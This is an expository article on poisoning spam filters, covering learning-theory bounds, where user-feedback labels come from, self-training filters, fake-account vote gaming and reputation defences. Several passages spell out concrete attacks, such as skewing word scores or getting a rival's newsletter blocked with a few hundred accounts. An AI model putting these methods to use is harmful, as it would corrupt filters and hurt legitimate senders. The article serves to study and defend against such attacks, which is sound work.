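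In one of their examples, two learners both fit the training data perfectly, but one is much easier to attack. All messages lie along a line, each candidate rule marks one interval as spam, and all the mail is in fact ham. The first learner marks the longest interval that contains no known ham. To have a message blocked, the attacker sends correctly labelled ham that fills the other gaps until the gap around that message is the longest. This works for every message that isn't already in the training set, so the attackable rate is 100%. The second learner marks the shortest interval that fits the data, or nothing if it has seen no spam. With m training examples, its attackable rate is roughly 1/m.

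For linear rules with two or more features, Blum and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee a low attackable rate, however much honest data it has. In the three-dimensional version of the proof, all the honest examples lie on a circle on a sphere, exactly on the boundary of the true rule, and are labelled positive. The attacker draws a second circle that touches the first at the chosen message and adds points from it, whose true label is negative. The two circles are mirror images, so a different linear rule would fit the data equally well but give the chosen message the opposite label, and the learner can only guess between them and is wrong half the time.

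The honest examples in this proof lie right on the boundary, which is unrealistic. If there is a gap, or margin, between the two classes, learning becomes possible again, but the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of features. For a margin of 1/8 and n features (more than 256), Blum and colleagues constructed cases in which every learner needs more than

e^((n−1)/128) / (192 ε)

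honest examples to bring the expected attackable rate down to ε. With 10,000 features and ε = 1/16, this is about 7 × 10³² messages. A support vector machine can need exponentially many examples even if the attacker adds only one. These are worst cases, and real mail may be much easier to protect. They do show that correct labels and a clear gap between spam and ham aren't enough for a general guarantee.

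The number of injected messages matters more here than it did for the overall error. If the attacker can add at most t messages, a learner can achieve an attackable rate of ε with about dt/ε honest examples, up to logarithmic factors, and for some classes no learner can do substantially better. To achieve this rate, the learner splits the training data at random into 10t + 1 blocks, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. The attacker can contaminate at most t blocks, so the vote is wrong only if at least 4t + 1 uncontaminated classifiers also misclassify the message.

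### Forcing mistakes on the attacker's own messages

An attacker who sends mail gives the filter messages to classify as well as messages to learn from. One message can serve both purposes, because the filter classifies it and then learns its correct label.

Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, studied this situation for programs that learn to recognise computer worms. Such a program looks for a signature, a set of byte patterns that all occur together in the malicious traffic. If the true signature has n patterns and the attacker plants decoys so that each pattern has r equally plausible candidates, there are rⁿ possible signatures. Venkataraman and colleagues proved that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to make at least n log r mistakes, even if it receives the correct label after every prediction. A learner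 that makes random choices will make at least half that many on average.

A learner that isn't allowed to make one kind of mistake is easier to exploit. With n = 5 and r = 10, the general bound is about 17 mistakes (with base-2 logarithms). If the learner must never block harmless traffic, the attacker can make it miss 45 malicious samples. If it must never miss a malicious sample, the attacker can cause 99,999 false alarms. Mail services tolerate very few false positives, so they are closer to the first case. If a spam filter worked with signatures like these, that low tolerance would make it easier to get spam through.

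The attacks are weaker when malicious and normal traffic have little in common. If at most half of the patterns in a signature ever occur together in normal traffic, the bound for linear classifiers falls to log₂ r, or about 3 mistakes in this example. All these bounds also assume that the true signature stays the same, so the learner can eventually find it, but spammers can change what they sell.

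### Letting the filter say "unsure"

For some very simple classes of rules, an attacker can force unlimited mistakes on a learner that has to classify every message. Suppose each message has a score between 0 and 1, and everything above an unknown threshold is spam. The VC dimension of this class is only 1. The attacker keeps sending messages with scores in the range where the threshold might still be. Each label narrows the range, but it always contains more scores the attacker can use.

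The attack fails if the filter can abstain, roughly as SpamBayes does with its "unsure" verdict. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) analyses a stream of T correctly labelled messages, some honest and the rest chosen by the attacker. A wrong verdict always counts as an error. An abstention counts only if the message was honest, because setting an attacker's message aside does no harm. In the threshold example, a filter that abstains whenever its past data do not determine the label makes no wrong verdicts, and it abstains on at most about 2 log T honest messages on average.

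For more complicated rules, this policy may abstain too often. Goel and colleagues designed a learner that measures how much uncertainty would remain under each possible label. It calculates this as the probability that the surviving rules could label a random group of honest messages in every possible way. If a lot of uncertainty would remain under either label, the learner abstains. Otherwise it picks the label that would leave more, so that a mistake removes much of the uncertainty. The expected number of mistakes is at most d² log T, with at most 6d abstentions on honest mail, however many messages the attacker sends.

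The learner needs to know the distribution of honest messages, though not their labels. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improved the bound on mistakes to the order of d log T. For d = 1 and T = one million messages, the result allows at most 48 mistakes and an average of two abstentions on honest mail.

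If the learner doesn't know what honest mail looks like, it does considerably worse. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that the total number of errors can then be at least on the order of √T, even for d = 1. They divide the stream into about √T blocks, only one of which is honest, and design the others so that the learner can't tell which block is honest. The learner runs a risk of about 1/√T whether it abstains on a message or classifies it, and these risks add up to about √T over T messages.

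Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, showed that learning is still possible for every class with a finite VC dimension if the attacker chooses the injected messages in advance. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off against that attacker, which is about T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) abstentions on honest mail for any α the learner chooses between 0 and 1. Balancing the two gives a total of order √(dT). Essentially the same bounds hold if the learner never receives the labels of messages on which it abstained, which matters because users may never look at those messages. Similar bounds against attackers who adapt as they go are known only for certain classes, including linear rules.

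The results for linear rules are compatible with those of Blum and colleagues, who showed that such rules can't be protected against targeted attacks. Edelman and Goel explain that the two results use different measures. An attacker may need many injected messages to get one chosen message misclassified, which adds only one error to the total. But that one error could lose a company a contract, so the abstention results are much more reassuring about indiscriminate attacks than about targeted ones.

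### Mail without one true rule

All the guarantees for correctly labelled injections assume that there is one true rule, and disputed mail breaks this assumption. Suppose 1,000 people receive the same newsletter, and 550 honestly label it ham and 450 spam. Any rule based only on the message will disagree with at least 450 of them, and the best such rule calls it ham.

An attacker can now change the verdict without causing any dishonest labels. They send the same newsletter to 200 people who never signed up, and 180 of them report it. The totals become 570 for ham and 630 for spam, so the rule that best fits the data blocks the newsletter for everyone, including the people who wanted it. The attacker couldn't make the true rule look wrong in the argument for a single true rule, but here every rule already disagrees with some labels, and the attacker can influence how many by choosing the recipients.

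This can also happen with mail that isn't disputed, because a filter may lack the features that distinguish two kinds of message. If its only feature is the word "offer", it can't tell 60 job offers from 40 pill offers, and the best rule is to accept them all. If users then correctly report another 30 pill offers as spam, blocking every offer fits the data better.

Blum and colleagues restricted their work to cases with a true rule because it is unclear what "clean-label" should mean without one. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, proposed a definition in which the attacker chooses only the message and the label is drawn at random, as it would be for an honest message with the same content. Heinzler proved that a learner allowed to abstain can still do well for threshold rules if every label has the same chance of being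 wrong. Disagreement about newsletters is instead concentrated in certain kinds of mail, which an attacker can recognise and send on purpose.

In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) studied a stronger attacker, who can alter a share q of the training examples, including their labels, to get a particular message misclassified. If a true rule exists, the best achievable error is of order dq. If none exists, the attacker can add an error of order √(dq) to that of the best available rule. If d is 10 and q is 0.01%, these expressions come to 0.1% and about 3%, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The learner must also make some choices at random, because an attacker can drive the error of any deterministic learner close to 100% by altering a small share of the data.

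## Where the labels in a user-feedback filter come from

The argument that poisoning by mail is a small threat has a second premise, which is that the labelling oracle labels injected messages correctly. A mail service can use several oracles at once, so whether the premise holds depends on which one labels the attacker's message.

| Source of the label | Who sets it | Messages that reach them | What an attacker gains |
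|---|---|---|---|
| "Report spam" button | Any account holder | Mail in that person's inbox | Spam labels for anything readers reliably report |
| "Not spam" button | Any account holder who looks in the spam folder | Mail the filter put there | Ham labels, mostly from accounts the attacker owns |
| Moving or deleting a message | An account holder who may not mean to label anything | Mail that person deals with | Labels that depend on how the provider reads the action |
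| Silence | The provider, by a rule that unreported mail is ham | Delivered mail that nobody reports | Ham labels for spam that readers ignore |
| The filter's own verdict | The current filter | All the mail it classifies | Either label, after testing drafts |
| Trap address | The provider, in advance | Everything sent to the address | Spam labels for any text, once the attacker knows the address |
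| Paid or volunteer labellers | People the provider recruits | Mail the provider picks | The label an honest reader would give, including honest mistakes |

### Reports and complaint limits

*Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor, 2009) describes a system with one button for reporting inbox messages as "this is spam" and another for reporting messages in the spam folder as "this is not spam". Each button therefore corrects one kind of mistake, and neither records that a user agrees with the filter.

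Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009) note in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* that most users give very little feedback, although the total comes to many millions of emails a day.

Providers' limits for bulk senders show how much a single report can matter. Gmail counts anyone who sends about 5,000 messages to personal accounts within 24 hours as a bulk sender. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* tells these senders to keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Delivery worsens gradually as the rate rises. A sender above 0.3% also becomes ineligible for Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below that level for seven consecutive days. According to emailexpert's *Gmail's 0.1% spam threshold just became a warning, not a target*, Google's dashboard for senders now displays a warning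 above 0.1%.

Yahoo also sets a complaint rate limit of 0.3% of mail that reaches the inbox. The email vendor Palisade, which checked the rules in July 2026, says Yahoo may delay mail from domains with high complaint rates. Microsoft's *Fighting Junk Email* gives no figure for Outlook.com, but says reports help Microsoft decide whether to block or filter later messages from the same sender.

If 5,000 messages reach Gmail inboxes, 15 spam reports are enough to reach the 0.3% limit, even though the other 4,985 recipients did not complain. A report therefore counts as far stronger evidence than the lack of one, and a few dishonest accounts could do a sender real harm.

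However, an outsider can't raise a competitor's complaint rate by filling spam with the competitor's vocabulary. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* explains that the published rate covers only mail with a valid DKIM signature, and the attacker can't sign for the competitor's domain. This attack can only work on the parts of the filter that use message content.

Providers also learn from what people do without pressing either button. Google's dashboard shows senders when recipients aren't opening their mail or interacting with it. These signals are harder to interpret than reports. Someone who deletes a message unread may never have wanted it, or may have learned all they needed from the subject line, such as that a parcel had arrived.

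### Silence as consent

Some filters store a message as ham unless a user reports it as spam. People misclassify 3–7% of messages when researchers explicitly ask them to label mail, according to *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009). Cormack and Kołcz suggest that labels inferred from the "report spam" button may be less accurate still, because the filter treats unreported mail as ham.

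The effect on SpamBayes can be large. Suppose again that the filter has learned from 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and that a word has occurred in 5 of the ham and 50 of the spam, which gives it a score of 0.91. A spammer sends 101 advertisements containing the word. Ten recipients report theirs and 91 do nothing, so the filter stores 10 copies as spam and 91 as ham, and the word's score falls to 0.39. About nine in ten recipients would have to report the advertisement to keep the score at 0.91.

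These false labels fall mostly on spam that seems too dull or harmless for users to bother reporting, and a spammer can write such messages deliberately. For a filter that treats unreported mail as legitimate, premise 2 is therefore false in the respect that matters, because the attacker can predict what the oracle will mislabel. A provider can avoid the problem by leaving unreported mail out of training or giving it very little weight.

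### Mail that users never see

Users can correct only the mistakes they notice. They see spam in the inbox, but they find ham in the spam folder only if they look there, and a message that the server rejects never reaches any folder. Most corrections are therefore reports of spam that the filter missed.

Virus Bulletin's *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008) reports a poll of more than 1,000 visitors to the security magazine's website, of whom 52% regularly checked their spam folder for good mail and 12% never did. These visitors are probably more careful than most people.

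Records of behaviour suggest much less checking. In *Shades of Gray*, Isacenkova and Balzarotti (2014) studied 13 company mail servers with about 10,000 active users over six months. The servers quarantined mail from unknown senders until the sender solved a puzzle or the recipient released the message. Of 3.3 million quarantined messages, users opened about 104,000, or 3%, and approved about 42,000, or 1.3%. Users therefore reviewed few of the filter's decisions, but these figures don't show how many good messages they missed, because much of the rest was probably unwanted.

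The same selection affects complaint rates. Google warns senders that a very low rate may mean that Gmail is already putting most of their mail in the spam folder. A high rate can suddenly drop to zero for this reason. If Gmail sends 9,900 of a sender's 10,000 messages to the spam folder and nobody reports the other 100, the rate is 0%, although the mail may be as unwelcome as before.

The selection effect makes availability attacks last longer than integrity attacks. Recipients see the spam that poisoning lets through and report it, which helps correct the filter. But if poisoning sends a supplier's invoices to the spam folder, the filter gets corrected only if someone looks for them.

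### Filters that learn from their own verdicts

A filter can use its own classifications as labels instead of waiting for users to provide them. Bogofilter, an open-source filter similar to SpamBayes, has an "auto-update" option that adds each message to its spam or ham word list as soon as it classifies the message. *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, by Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz, reports that Bogofilter's documentation warns that errors may spread this way. They exploited the option in an experiment on election mail because it lets an attacker send many poisoned messages without relying on the victim to label them.

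SpamAssassin, another open-source filter, is more selective about which messages it learns from automatically. It adds up points from many tests and by default labels a message spam at 5 points or more. Its automatic learning ignores the points from the learned word scores. By default, it learns a message as ham only if the remaining tests give it less than 0.1 points, and as spam only if they give it more than 12.

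Automatic labels can work well when nobody is attacking. In *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, Cormack and Mojdeh trained several filters on labels from a commercial program that compared incoming mail with a database of reported spam. On a collection of 123,100 messages, the program missed 6.64% of the spam and blocked 0.63% of the ham. A word-counting filter trained only on those labels missed 0.29% of the spam and blocked the same share of ham.

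The pupil did better than its teacher because the teacher's mistakes had little to do with the text of a message. They mostly depended on whether somebody had already reported a similar one, so they looked like random noise to a filter that learned from text. Logistic regression learned the teacher's mistakes anyway and still missed 5.98%. With SpamAssassin as the teacher, on one person's mail, the three pupils missed between 18.9% and 31.4% of the spam, compared with 16.7% for SpamAssassin itself. SpamAssassin relies partly on patterns in the text, which a pupil can copy together with the errors they cause.

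An attacker chooses messages deliberately. Whenever the attacker's spam gets past a filter that learns from its own verdicts, the filter stores it as ham, so evading the filter also poisons it with no further effort. The attacker can predict the label by testing drafts, on a private copy if the filter is open source.

The attacker can also change the label that a later message gets. Suppose that SpamBayes learned from its own verdicts, and that only three words in a sales pitch affect its index. Each has appeared in 5 ham and 50 spam messages, as in the earlier example, and so scores 0.91. The pitch gets an index of 0.99, so the filter labels it spam. Now suppose the attacker first sends 202 messages that contain the same three words and twenty other words that each score 0.09. The filter classifies these messages as ham and stores them as ham. The scores of the three words drop to about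 0.20, and the index of the pitch drops to 0.09. The filter then accepts the unaltered pitch and stores it as ham too.

C(x) is 1 for this pitch because the preparatory messages decide its label. A filter that learns from its own verdicts can therefore violate premise 1 as well as premise 2. SpamAssassin's strict thresholds make this harder, because the first messages must score as almost perfectly clean on tests that don't learn from them. But the thresholds are public, and an attacker can check most drafts before sending them.

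At large services too, a spam filter's verdicts affect its later ones, at least through sender reputation. According to Google, a sender's reputation at Gmail is lowered both by messages that Gmail automatically flags as spam and by those that recipients report. A low reputation makes Gmail more likely to send the sender's next message to the spam folder.

### Trap addresses

A trap address, or honeypot, is an email address that nobody uses for real correspondence, so the provider assumes that anything sent there is spam. Zheleva and colleagues mention such accounts as a source of data for building and testing filters, and Adobe's *Verizon Media Group (Yahoo, AOL, Verizon, etc.)* lists both traps and complaints as factors that affect a sender's reputation at Yahoo.

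The assumption that all mail sent to a trap address is spam is very reliable for ordinary bulk spam, because the sender doesn't know which addresses are traps. An attacker who discovers one can get any text labelled as spam by sending it there. Even a copy of a bank's monthly newsletter would enter training as spam, although a careful reader might call it ham. Nelson and colleagues assume this situation in their attacks on SpamBayes, where every attack message becomes a spam example.

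Somebody could also type the trap address into a competitor's newsletter sign-up form. The competitor would then send genuine, properly signed mail to the trap, and a reputation system would count that mail against the competitor. Google advises senders to confirm every address before subscribing it. This prevents the attack as long as the trap never answers the confirmation message and the provider doesn't count that message against the sender.

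### How often honest readers are wrong

Researchers have measured labelling errors mainly with volunteers. In 2006, the website SpamOrHam showed visitors random messages from a public collection of 92,189 emails, which the organisers of a filtering competition had already labelled carefully. Most of the ham came from the energy company Enron. Visitors saw each message as a picture and as raw source text, then clicked "This is Spam", "This is Ham" or "I'm not sure" (Virus Bulletin, 2006).

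Cormack and Kołcz compared votes with the organisers' labels for the 80,476 messages that had at least two votes. A randomly chosen vote differed from the organisers' label on 6.9% of messages. Two votes on the same message differed 10% of the time, which implies that each voter made a random error on about 5% of messages. Sculley and Cormack's *Going Mini* (2009) reports non-expert error rates of 4% and 5% on two collections and 16% on a third.

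In *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (2008), Sculley and Cormack studied how errors in user feedback affect spam filters. They trained filters with labels corrupted at random and with labels containing real human errors. Both kinds of error did substantial damage, and the human errors did more. Several remedies helped, but none brought the filters close to their performance with clean labels. A support vector machine restrained from fitting unusual examples too closely coped well with the random errors but only moderately well with the human ones.

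Cormack and Kołcz repeated the exercise in more detail. They trained 17 filters in sequence on one SpamOrHam vote per message and scored them against the organisers' labels, adjusting each filter so that it made errors on ham and spam at the same rate:

| Filter | Error with usual settings | Error with noise-tolerant settings |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4.27% | 2.13% |
| Support vector machine | 5.99% | 1.82% |

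With careful labels, logistic regression misclassifies less than 0.5% of this collection. Its noise-tolerant setting is a learning rate one-tenth as high, so no single label can move the weights very far.

Even the organisers' labels contain mistakes, which make a good filter look worse than it is. Cormack and Kołcz therefore combined the verdicts of all the filters into a new set of labels. The noise-tolerant support vector machine had an error rate of only 0.85% when measured against these labels. They concluded that filters cope about equally well with human and random errors, and that the earlier, worse result was largely due to mistakes in the labels used for scoring. The filters might share some errors, which the combined labels would hide, but the evidence that the earlier result understated their accuracy is convincing.

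Honest labelling mistakes at a rate of 5–7% don't ruin a well-chosen filter. For an attacker, the pattern of the mistakes matters more than the rate. SpamOrHam visitors disagreed with 10.5% of the organisers' ham labels but only 4.2% of their spam labels. Part of this gap may be because the visitors were judging strangers' mail and couldn't tell which newsletters an Enron employee had asked for. *Genre-based decomposition of email class noise* (2009) found that labelling errors can depend substantially on content, so some kinds of message are mislabelled far more often than average, and an attacker can choose to send those kinds.

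People also often label a message after looking at only part of it. Isacenkova and Balzarotti cite a figure of 70% for decisions based only on the sender's name and subject line. In those cases the body doesn't affect the label, but the filter learns from the whole message. An attacker can therefore get the body text labelled as spam by putting an obvious pill advertisement in the subject line, or get a false ham label by using a plausible subject line.

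### Mail that readers dispute

Much of the disagreement concerns mail that has no single correct label, such as newsletters and special offers, which researchers call gray mail. In 2012, Hotmail estimated that gray mail caused 75% of all spam complaints, according to Isacenkova and Balzarotti. They also cite an estimate that one-third of users consider marketing mail from familiar senders to be spam, while two-thirds would rather receive it.

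Users may report a message without believing it is spam. Google warns that people are more likely to report unwanted mail if it lacks a one-click unsubscribe link, which suggests that some use the spam button to leave a mailing list. The provider then receives a spam label for a newsletter that the same person may have requested a year earlier.

A service can at least identify gray mail, which some users consider spam and others don't. In *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail*, Yih, McCann and Kołcz (2007) compared four detection methods and found that the most reliable was to look for campaigns, meaning batches of nearly identical messages, that different users had labelled differently. Even an imperfect detector improved an ordinary spam filter.

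*Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) argues that even the best possible shared filter will do badly on gray mail unless it accounts for each user's preferences. Adding a small model of each user to the shared filter caught up to 40% more spam. Personalisation also limits an attacker who turns some recipients against a newsletter, since their reports then have less effect on filtering for the people who enjoy it.

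### Asking chosen users about random messages

Microsoft developed a way to collect labels that doesn't depend on who complains. In *Feedback loop for spam prevention*, Goodman, Heckerman and colleagues (2007) patented a system that picks incoming messages at random and asks selected users to vote on whether each is legitimate or junk. A follow-up patent with the same title specifies that the system can also select messages the filter has already marked as spam, and that it then doesn't move them to the junk folder or delete them.

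For years, Hotmail asked volunteers to label their own email. It invited active customers to take part and sent those who agreed messages with the subject line "Junk E-mail Classification", according to ClickZ's *Hotmail's People Factor Sets the Rules*. Each message contained an email originally addressed to that customer, who rated it "junk" or "not junk". *Filtering Spam E-mail on a Global Scale* (Hulten, Goodman and Rounthwaite, 2004) analysed a collection that 100,000 of these volunteers had labelled. Microsoft's page on Outlook.com still lists an opt-in classification programme among the sources that train its filter.

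Random selection removes most of the bias described so far. The ham labels come from people who have looked at the message, so the filter doesn't have to infer a label when a user reports nothing. It also trains on ham that it would otherwise have hidden. But users still make honest mistakes. Cormack and Kołcz studied 198,574 messages that a large provider had labelled by asking the recipients, and found signs of about as much random error as in the SpamOrHam votes.

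An attacker's main obstacle is that they can't choose which message is rated or who rates it. Suppose a service has 100 million mailboxes and a panel of 100,000 volunteers, each of whom receives 50 messages a day and is asked to rate one. A spammer who writes to a million mailboxes at random will reach about 1,000 volunteers, and about 20 of them will be asked about the message. The spammer can't add labels by pressing a button in an account outside the panel. Sending more mail produces more labels, but they still come from honest readers.

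The protection weakens if the attacker's own accounts get onto the panel. If the service invited people at random, an attacker with 100,000 accounts, or 0.1% of the total, would hold about 100 of the panel's 100,000 places. Each volunteer rates mail from their own mailbox, so the attacker could fill those 100 mailboxes with copies of a single message. That message would then receive 100 dishonest labels a day, against the 20 honest ones in the example. To prevent this, a service would have to choose the panel more carefully than at random, or limit how many labels any one campaign can collect from accounts that receive little other mail.

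## Fake and hijacked accounts that vote, and the measures against them

A spammer with an account at a mail provider can press "spam" and "not spam" like any other user. If the provider gives accounts to anyone and trains its filter on everyone's clicks, the spammer can become part of the labelling oracle. This casts doubt on Premise 1, that the attacker does not influence the oracle. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) uses the term *vote gaming* for false "not spam" votes on spam. False spam reports on good mail are the same abuse in reverse.

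Vote gaming takes many accounts, which the attacker can create or steal. *BotGraph*, a paper on detecting fake accounts, describes spammers who used infected computers to register millions of accounts at AOL, Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo, then sent billions of spam messages from those accounts. The mail came from the providers' own servers, so checking the server's reputation did not stop it. Hijacked accounts belong to real people and have a history of ordinary use, which helps them get past several of the defences below.

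### Cases at large mail services

In June 2010 Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen, a Connecticut man with a long record as a spammer, along with several associates and companies. According to Microsoft's announcement of the suit, Scarrow's *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, the defendants opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate by hand. According to the complaint, as reported in MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*, the accounts moved up to 200,000 of the defendants' own messages a day from junk folders to inboxes. An associate of Mizhen then cited the resulting statistics to Microsoft as proof that people wanted the mail, and Microsoft unblocked it.

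If this is right, the false votes misled Microsoft's staff as well as its filter. Human review was no protection because the staff relied on the same votes.

The scheme was inexpensive. *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again* (Claburn, 2010) reports the complaint's allegation that one defendant supplied verified Hotmail accounts for as little as $15 per thousand. At that price, a million accounts would have cost $15,000. If a million accounts shared 200,000 votes a day, each would vote once every five days on average, so none had to be unusually busy. At three seconds a vote, each day's votes would take about 170 hours, or a day's work for 21 people.

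The defendants had also allegedly joined two free Microsoft programmes under false pretences. These programmes gave them detailed data about their own mail, which could have shown them whether the votes were working.

All these details come from Microsoft's complaint, and Mizhen did not respond to MediaPost's request for comment. Still, Microsoft had little reason to invent the embarrassing detail that it unblocked the spam itself. It is unclear how the case ended. An earlier suit, filed in 2003, ended with Mizhen agreeing to pay $2 million and to stop spamming Hotmail users. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) advised developers of filters that learn from users to keep the case in mind.

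Ramachandran and colleagues found the same abuse in four months of votes at a large web mail provider, where spammers used bots to control hijacked accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The filter then mislabelled the spam as legitimate, and the network addresses that sent it could keep sending for longer. Their detection method flagged 1.1 million accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

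They call these accounts "potentially compromised" because unusual voting is only indirect evidence of a hijacking. If 0.17% is the share of honest accounts that the method flags by mistake, a provider with 100 million honest accounts would wrongly flag 170,000. The number of flagged accounts also doesn't show how much extra spam reached inboxes.

Bursztein reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam", and that Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He does not say how many accounts were involved or whether any attempt succeeded. The attempts show that spammers still considered the method worth trying seven years after the Hotmail suit.

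Premise 1 is therefore false for some attackers on some services. If the allegations are true, a spammer changed how Hotmail treated unaltered messages and did so at a modest cost, which is enough to refute the premise. The premise is more likely to hold where outsiders can't open accounts. If a company trains its filter only on its employees' reports, an outsider has to hijack an employee's account to vote. Only the owner votes in a personal filter.

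"Not spam" votes are especially easy to manipulate because honest users cast so few. In a sample of reports from a large provider, Zheleva and colleagues counted about 1.5 million spam reports a day but only 30,000 "not spam" reports. The 200,000 a day alleged in the Hotmail case would be nearly seven times that smaller figure. The comparison is rough, since the sample may not include all of the provider's reports.

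### Reporting a rival's mail as spam

Bursztein calls the reverse abuse "feedback weaponization". Its aims include damaging competitors and taking revenge. In 2017, for example, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking. Bursztein also found a black-market post discussing how to use Google against a competitor.

An attacker can need far fewer votes to get good mail blocked than to rescue spam. Votes to rescue spam must compete with reports from everyone who dislikes it, while votes against good mail need only exceed a complaint limit set on the assumption that almost nobody will complain. If a shop sends its newsletter to 100,000 Gmail users, 300 reports put it at the 0.3% level that Google tells bulk senders never to reach. A competitor could subscribe 300 accounts and report every issue. At the prices alleged in the Hotmail case, the accounts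 would cost $4.50. Requiring new subscribers to confirm their addresses protects a sender against sign-ups in other people's names, but it doesn't stop this attack because the attacker can click the confirmation links.

The attacker can also use silent accounts to lower their complaint rate. If 5,000 recipients of a spam campaign submit 50 reports, the rate is 1%. If the attacker sends another 12,000 copies to accounts they own, and the provider counts those copies, the rate falls to 0.29%.

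Bursztein recommends that providers assess whether user feedback is authentic and combine it with other signals before penalising a sender. He also warns them not to assume that whoever benefits from fake votes is responsible for them, since attackers have promoted other people's legitimate content to get innocent users penalised. A shop's competitor could do this by casting obviously fake "not spam" votes for the shop's newsletter. If the provider discards suspicious votes without punishing the sender, the competitor gains nothing.

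### Limiting what each account can contribute

The simplest defence is a cap on the number of training examples that each user or network address can supply. A softer version uses decaying weights, so that each further vote from the same account counts for less. If an account's second vote counts one half, its third one third, and so on, its first 100 votes count as about 5.2 full votes. Bursztein recommends both methods to stop a small group of users from supplying a large part of the training data.

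Attenberg and colleagues note that caps have little effect on honest users, most of whom vote rarely. An attacker with a million accounts is also barely affected, because he needs only one vote from each. Bursztein adds that such limits encourage attackers to create fake accounts and use other people's computers. These limits are a major reason for the trade in accounts and network addresses.

A provider can also give votes from new accounts less weight. Suppose 200 honest users report a spam campaign, and the provider stores it under the label with the greater total weight. If every vote counts equally, 200 fake accounts voting "not spam" match the honest reports, and a 201st changes the label to "not spam". If a new account's vote counts one tenth as much, the attacker needs 2,000 accounts to match them. In general, matching H honest votes of weight 1 takes H/w accounts of weight w. The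 attacker's control over the label, C(x), is 0 below this number and 1 above it.

The discount multiplies the attacker's costs by ten, but at $15 per thousand accounts that only raises them from $3 to $30. It also reduces the weight of honest newcomers' reports. If 20 of the 200 honest reporters have new accounts, the honest side's weight drops to 182, and the attacker needs only 1,820 new accounts to match it. An attacker with 200 hijacked accounts avoids the discount, and one with 200 fake accounts can wait until they are no longer new. Zheleva and colleagues mention that a provider can make accounts harder to obtain by charging for them or requiring a phone number.

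### Giving more weight to reliable reporters

Zheleva and colleagues designed a system that weights users by their record instead of the age of their accounts. Each user has a trust score between 0 and 1. A new user starts at 0 and gains trust by being among the first to report a message that trusted users also identify as spam. The user loses trust by reporting a message as "not spam" after the system has already classified it as spam. The scores change as follows:

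after a reward: trust → trust + α(1 − trust)

after a penalty: trust → (1 − β) trust

A low α makes trust slow to build, and a high β makes it quick to lose. A user can receive only one reward a day but any number of penalties.

The system groups nearly identical messages into campaigns and adds up the scores of the trusted users who reported each campaign. If the total exceeds a threshold, it classifies the campaign as spam. "Not spam" reports don't affect the total, so an attacker can't use false ones to prevent a campaign from being classified as spam, and may lose trust by submitting them. Honest users can't use them to protect a good newsletter either. Zheleva and colleagues considered genuine "not spam" reports too rare to build a reliable system around, but suggested that trust earned through correct spam reports might help to identify them.

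Under these formulas, a new account that is rewarded every day for n days reaches a trust score of 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. If α is 0.1 and the system trusts only users above 0.9, an attacker has to wait 22 days for a new account to be trusted. If β is 0.9, a single false "not spam" report then cuts a score of 0.9 to 0.09, and regaining the lost trust takes another 21 days.

Zheleva and colleagues used much more lenient settings in their experiment on real reports, with α = 0.3, β = 0.5 and a trust threshold of 0.3. An account could become trusted in two days, with a score of 0.51. The system classified a campaign as spam when the reporters' combined trust exceeded 0.2% of the number of trusted users, which is about 70 for the largest group tested (34,803 users). An attacker with about 140 accounts could therefore get a newsletter blocked after two days. The Hotmail defendants could allegedly have bought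 140 accounts for about two dollars.

Stricter settings catch less spam, because even reliable users report rarely. When a single report was enough to identify a campaign, the 34,803 trusted users identified 43.8% of the spam campaigns that had got past the provider's existing filter. That share fell considerably when the system required several reports. The advantage of trusting these users is that they report faster. They sent 92% of their reports within a day of receiving the spam, compared with 83.5% for other users.

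The real reports came from a period when the system was not running, so no attackers were trying to deceive it. Zheleva and colleagues therefore also simulated 1,000 users, of whom 150 were malicious. The malicious users submitted half of all reports, and 70% of their reports were false "not spam" votes. With a trust threshold of 0.9, the simulation gave these results:

| Settings | Malicious share of trusted group | Share of honest users trusted |
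|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1, β = 0.1 | 2% | 99% |
| α = 0.1, β = 0.9 | 0% | 78% |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.1 | 14% | 100% |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.9 | 8% | 96% |

The strictest settings kept all the malicious users out, but also excluded 22% of the honest ones, who sometimes made mistakes.

Cloudmark, a commercial filtering company, has used reporter reputation in practice. Its service grew out of Vipul's Razor, an open-source project from 1998. According to Cloudmark, the service filters mail for some 180 million people and aims to identify spam from the first few reports. Zheleva and colleagues point out that Cloudmark has published few details of its algorithms, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the service resists attackers.

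### Attackers who build a reputation first

A patient attacker reports real spam correctly until the system trusts their accounts. They may even benefit from this work by reporting competing spammers. They can also sacrifice one of their own spam campaigns by reporting it before anyone else does. For this reason, Zheleva and colleagues recommend rewarding a random selection of the early reporters, although their experiment on real data rewarded the first.

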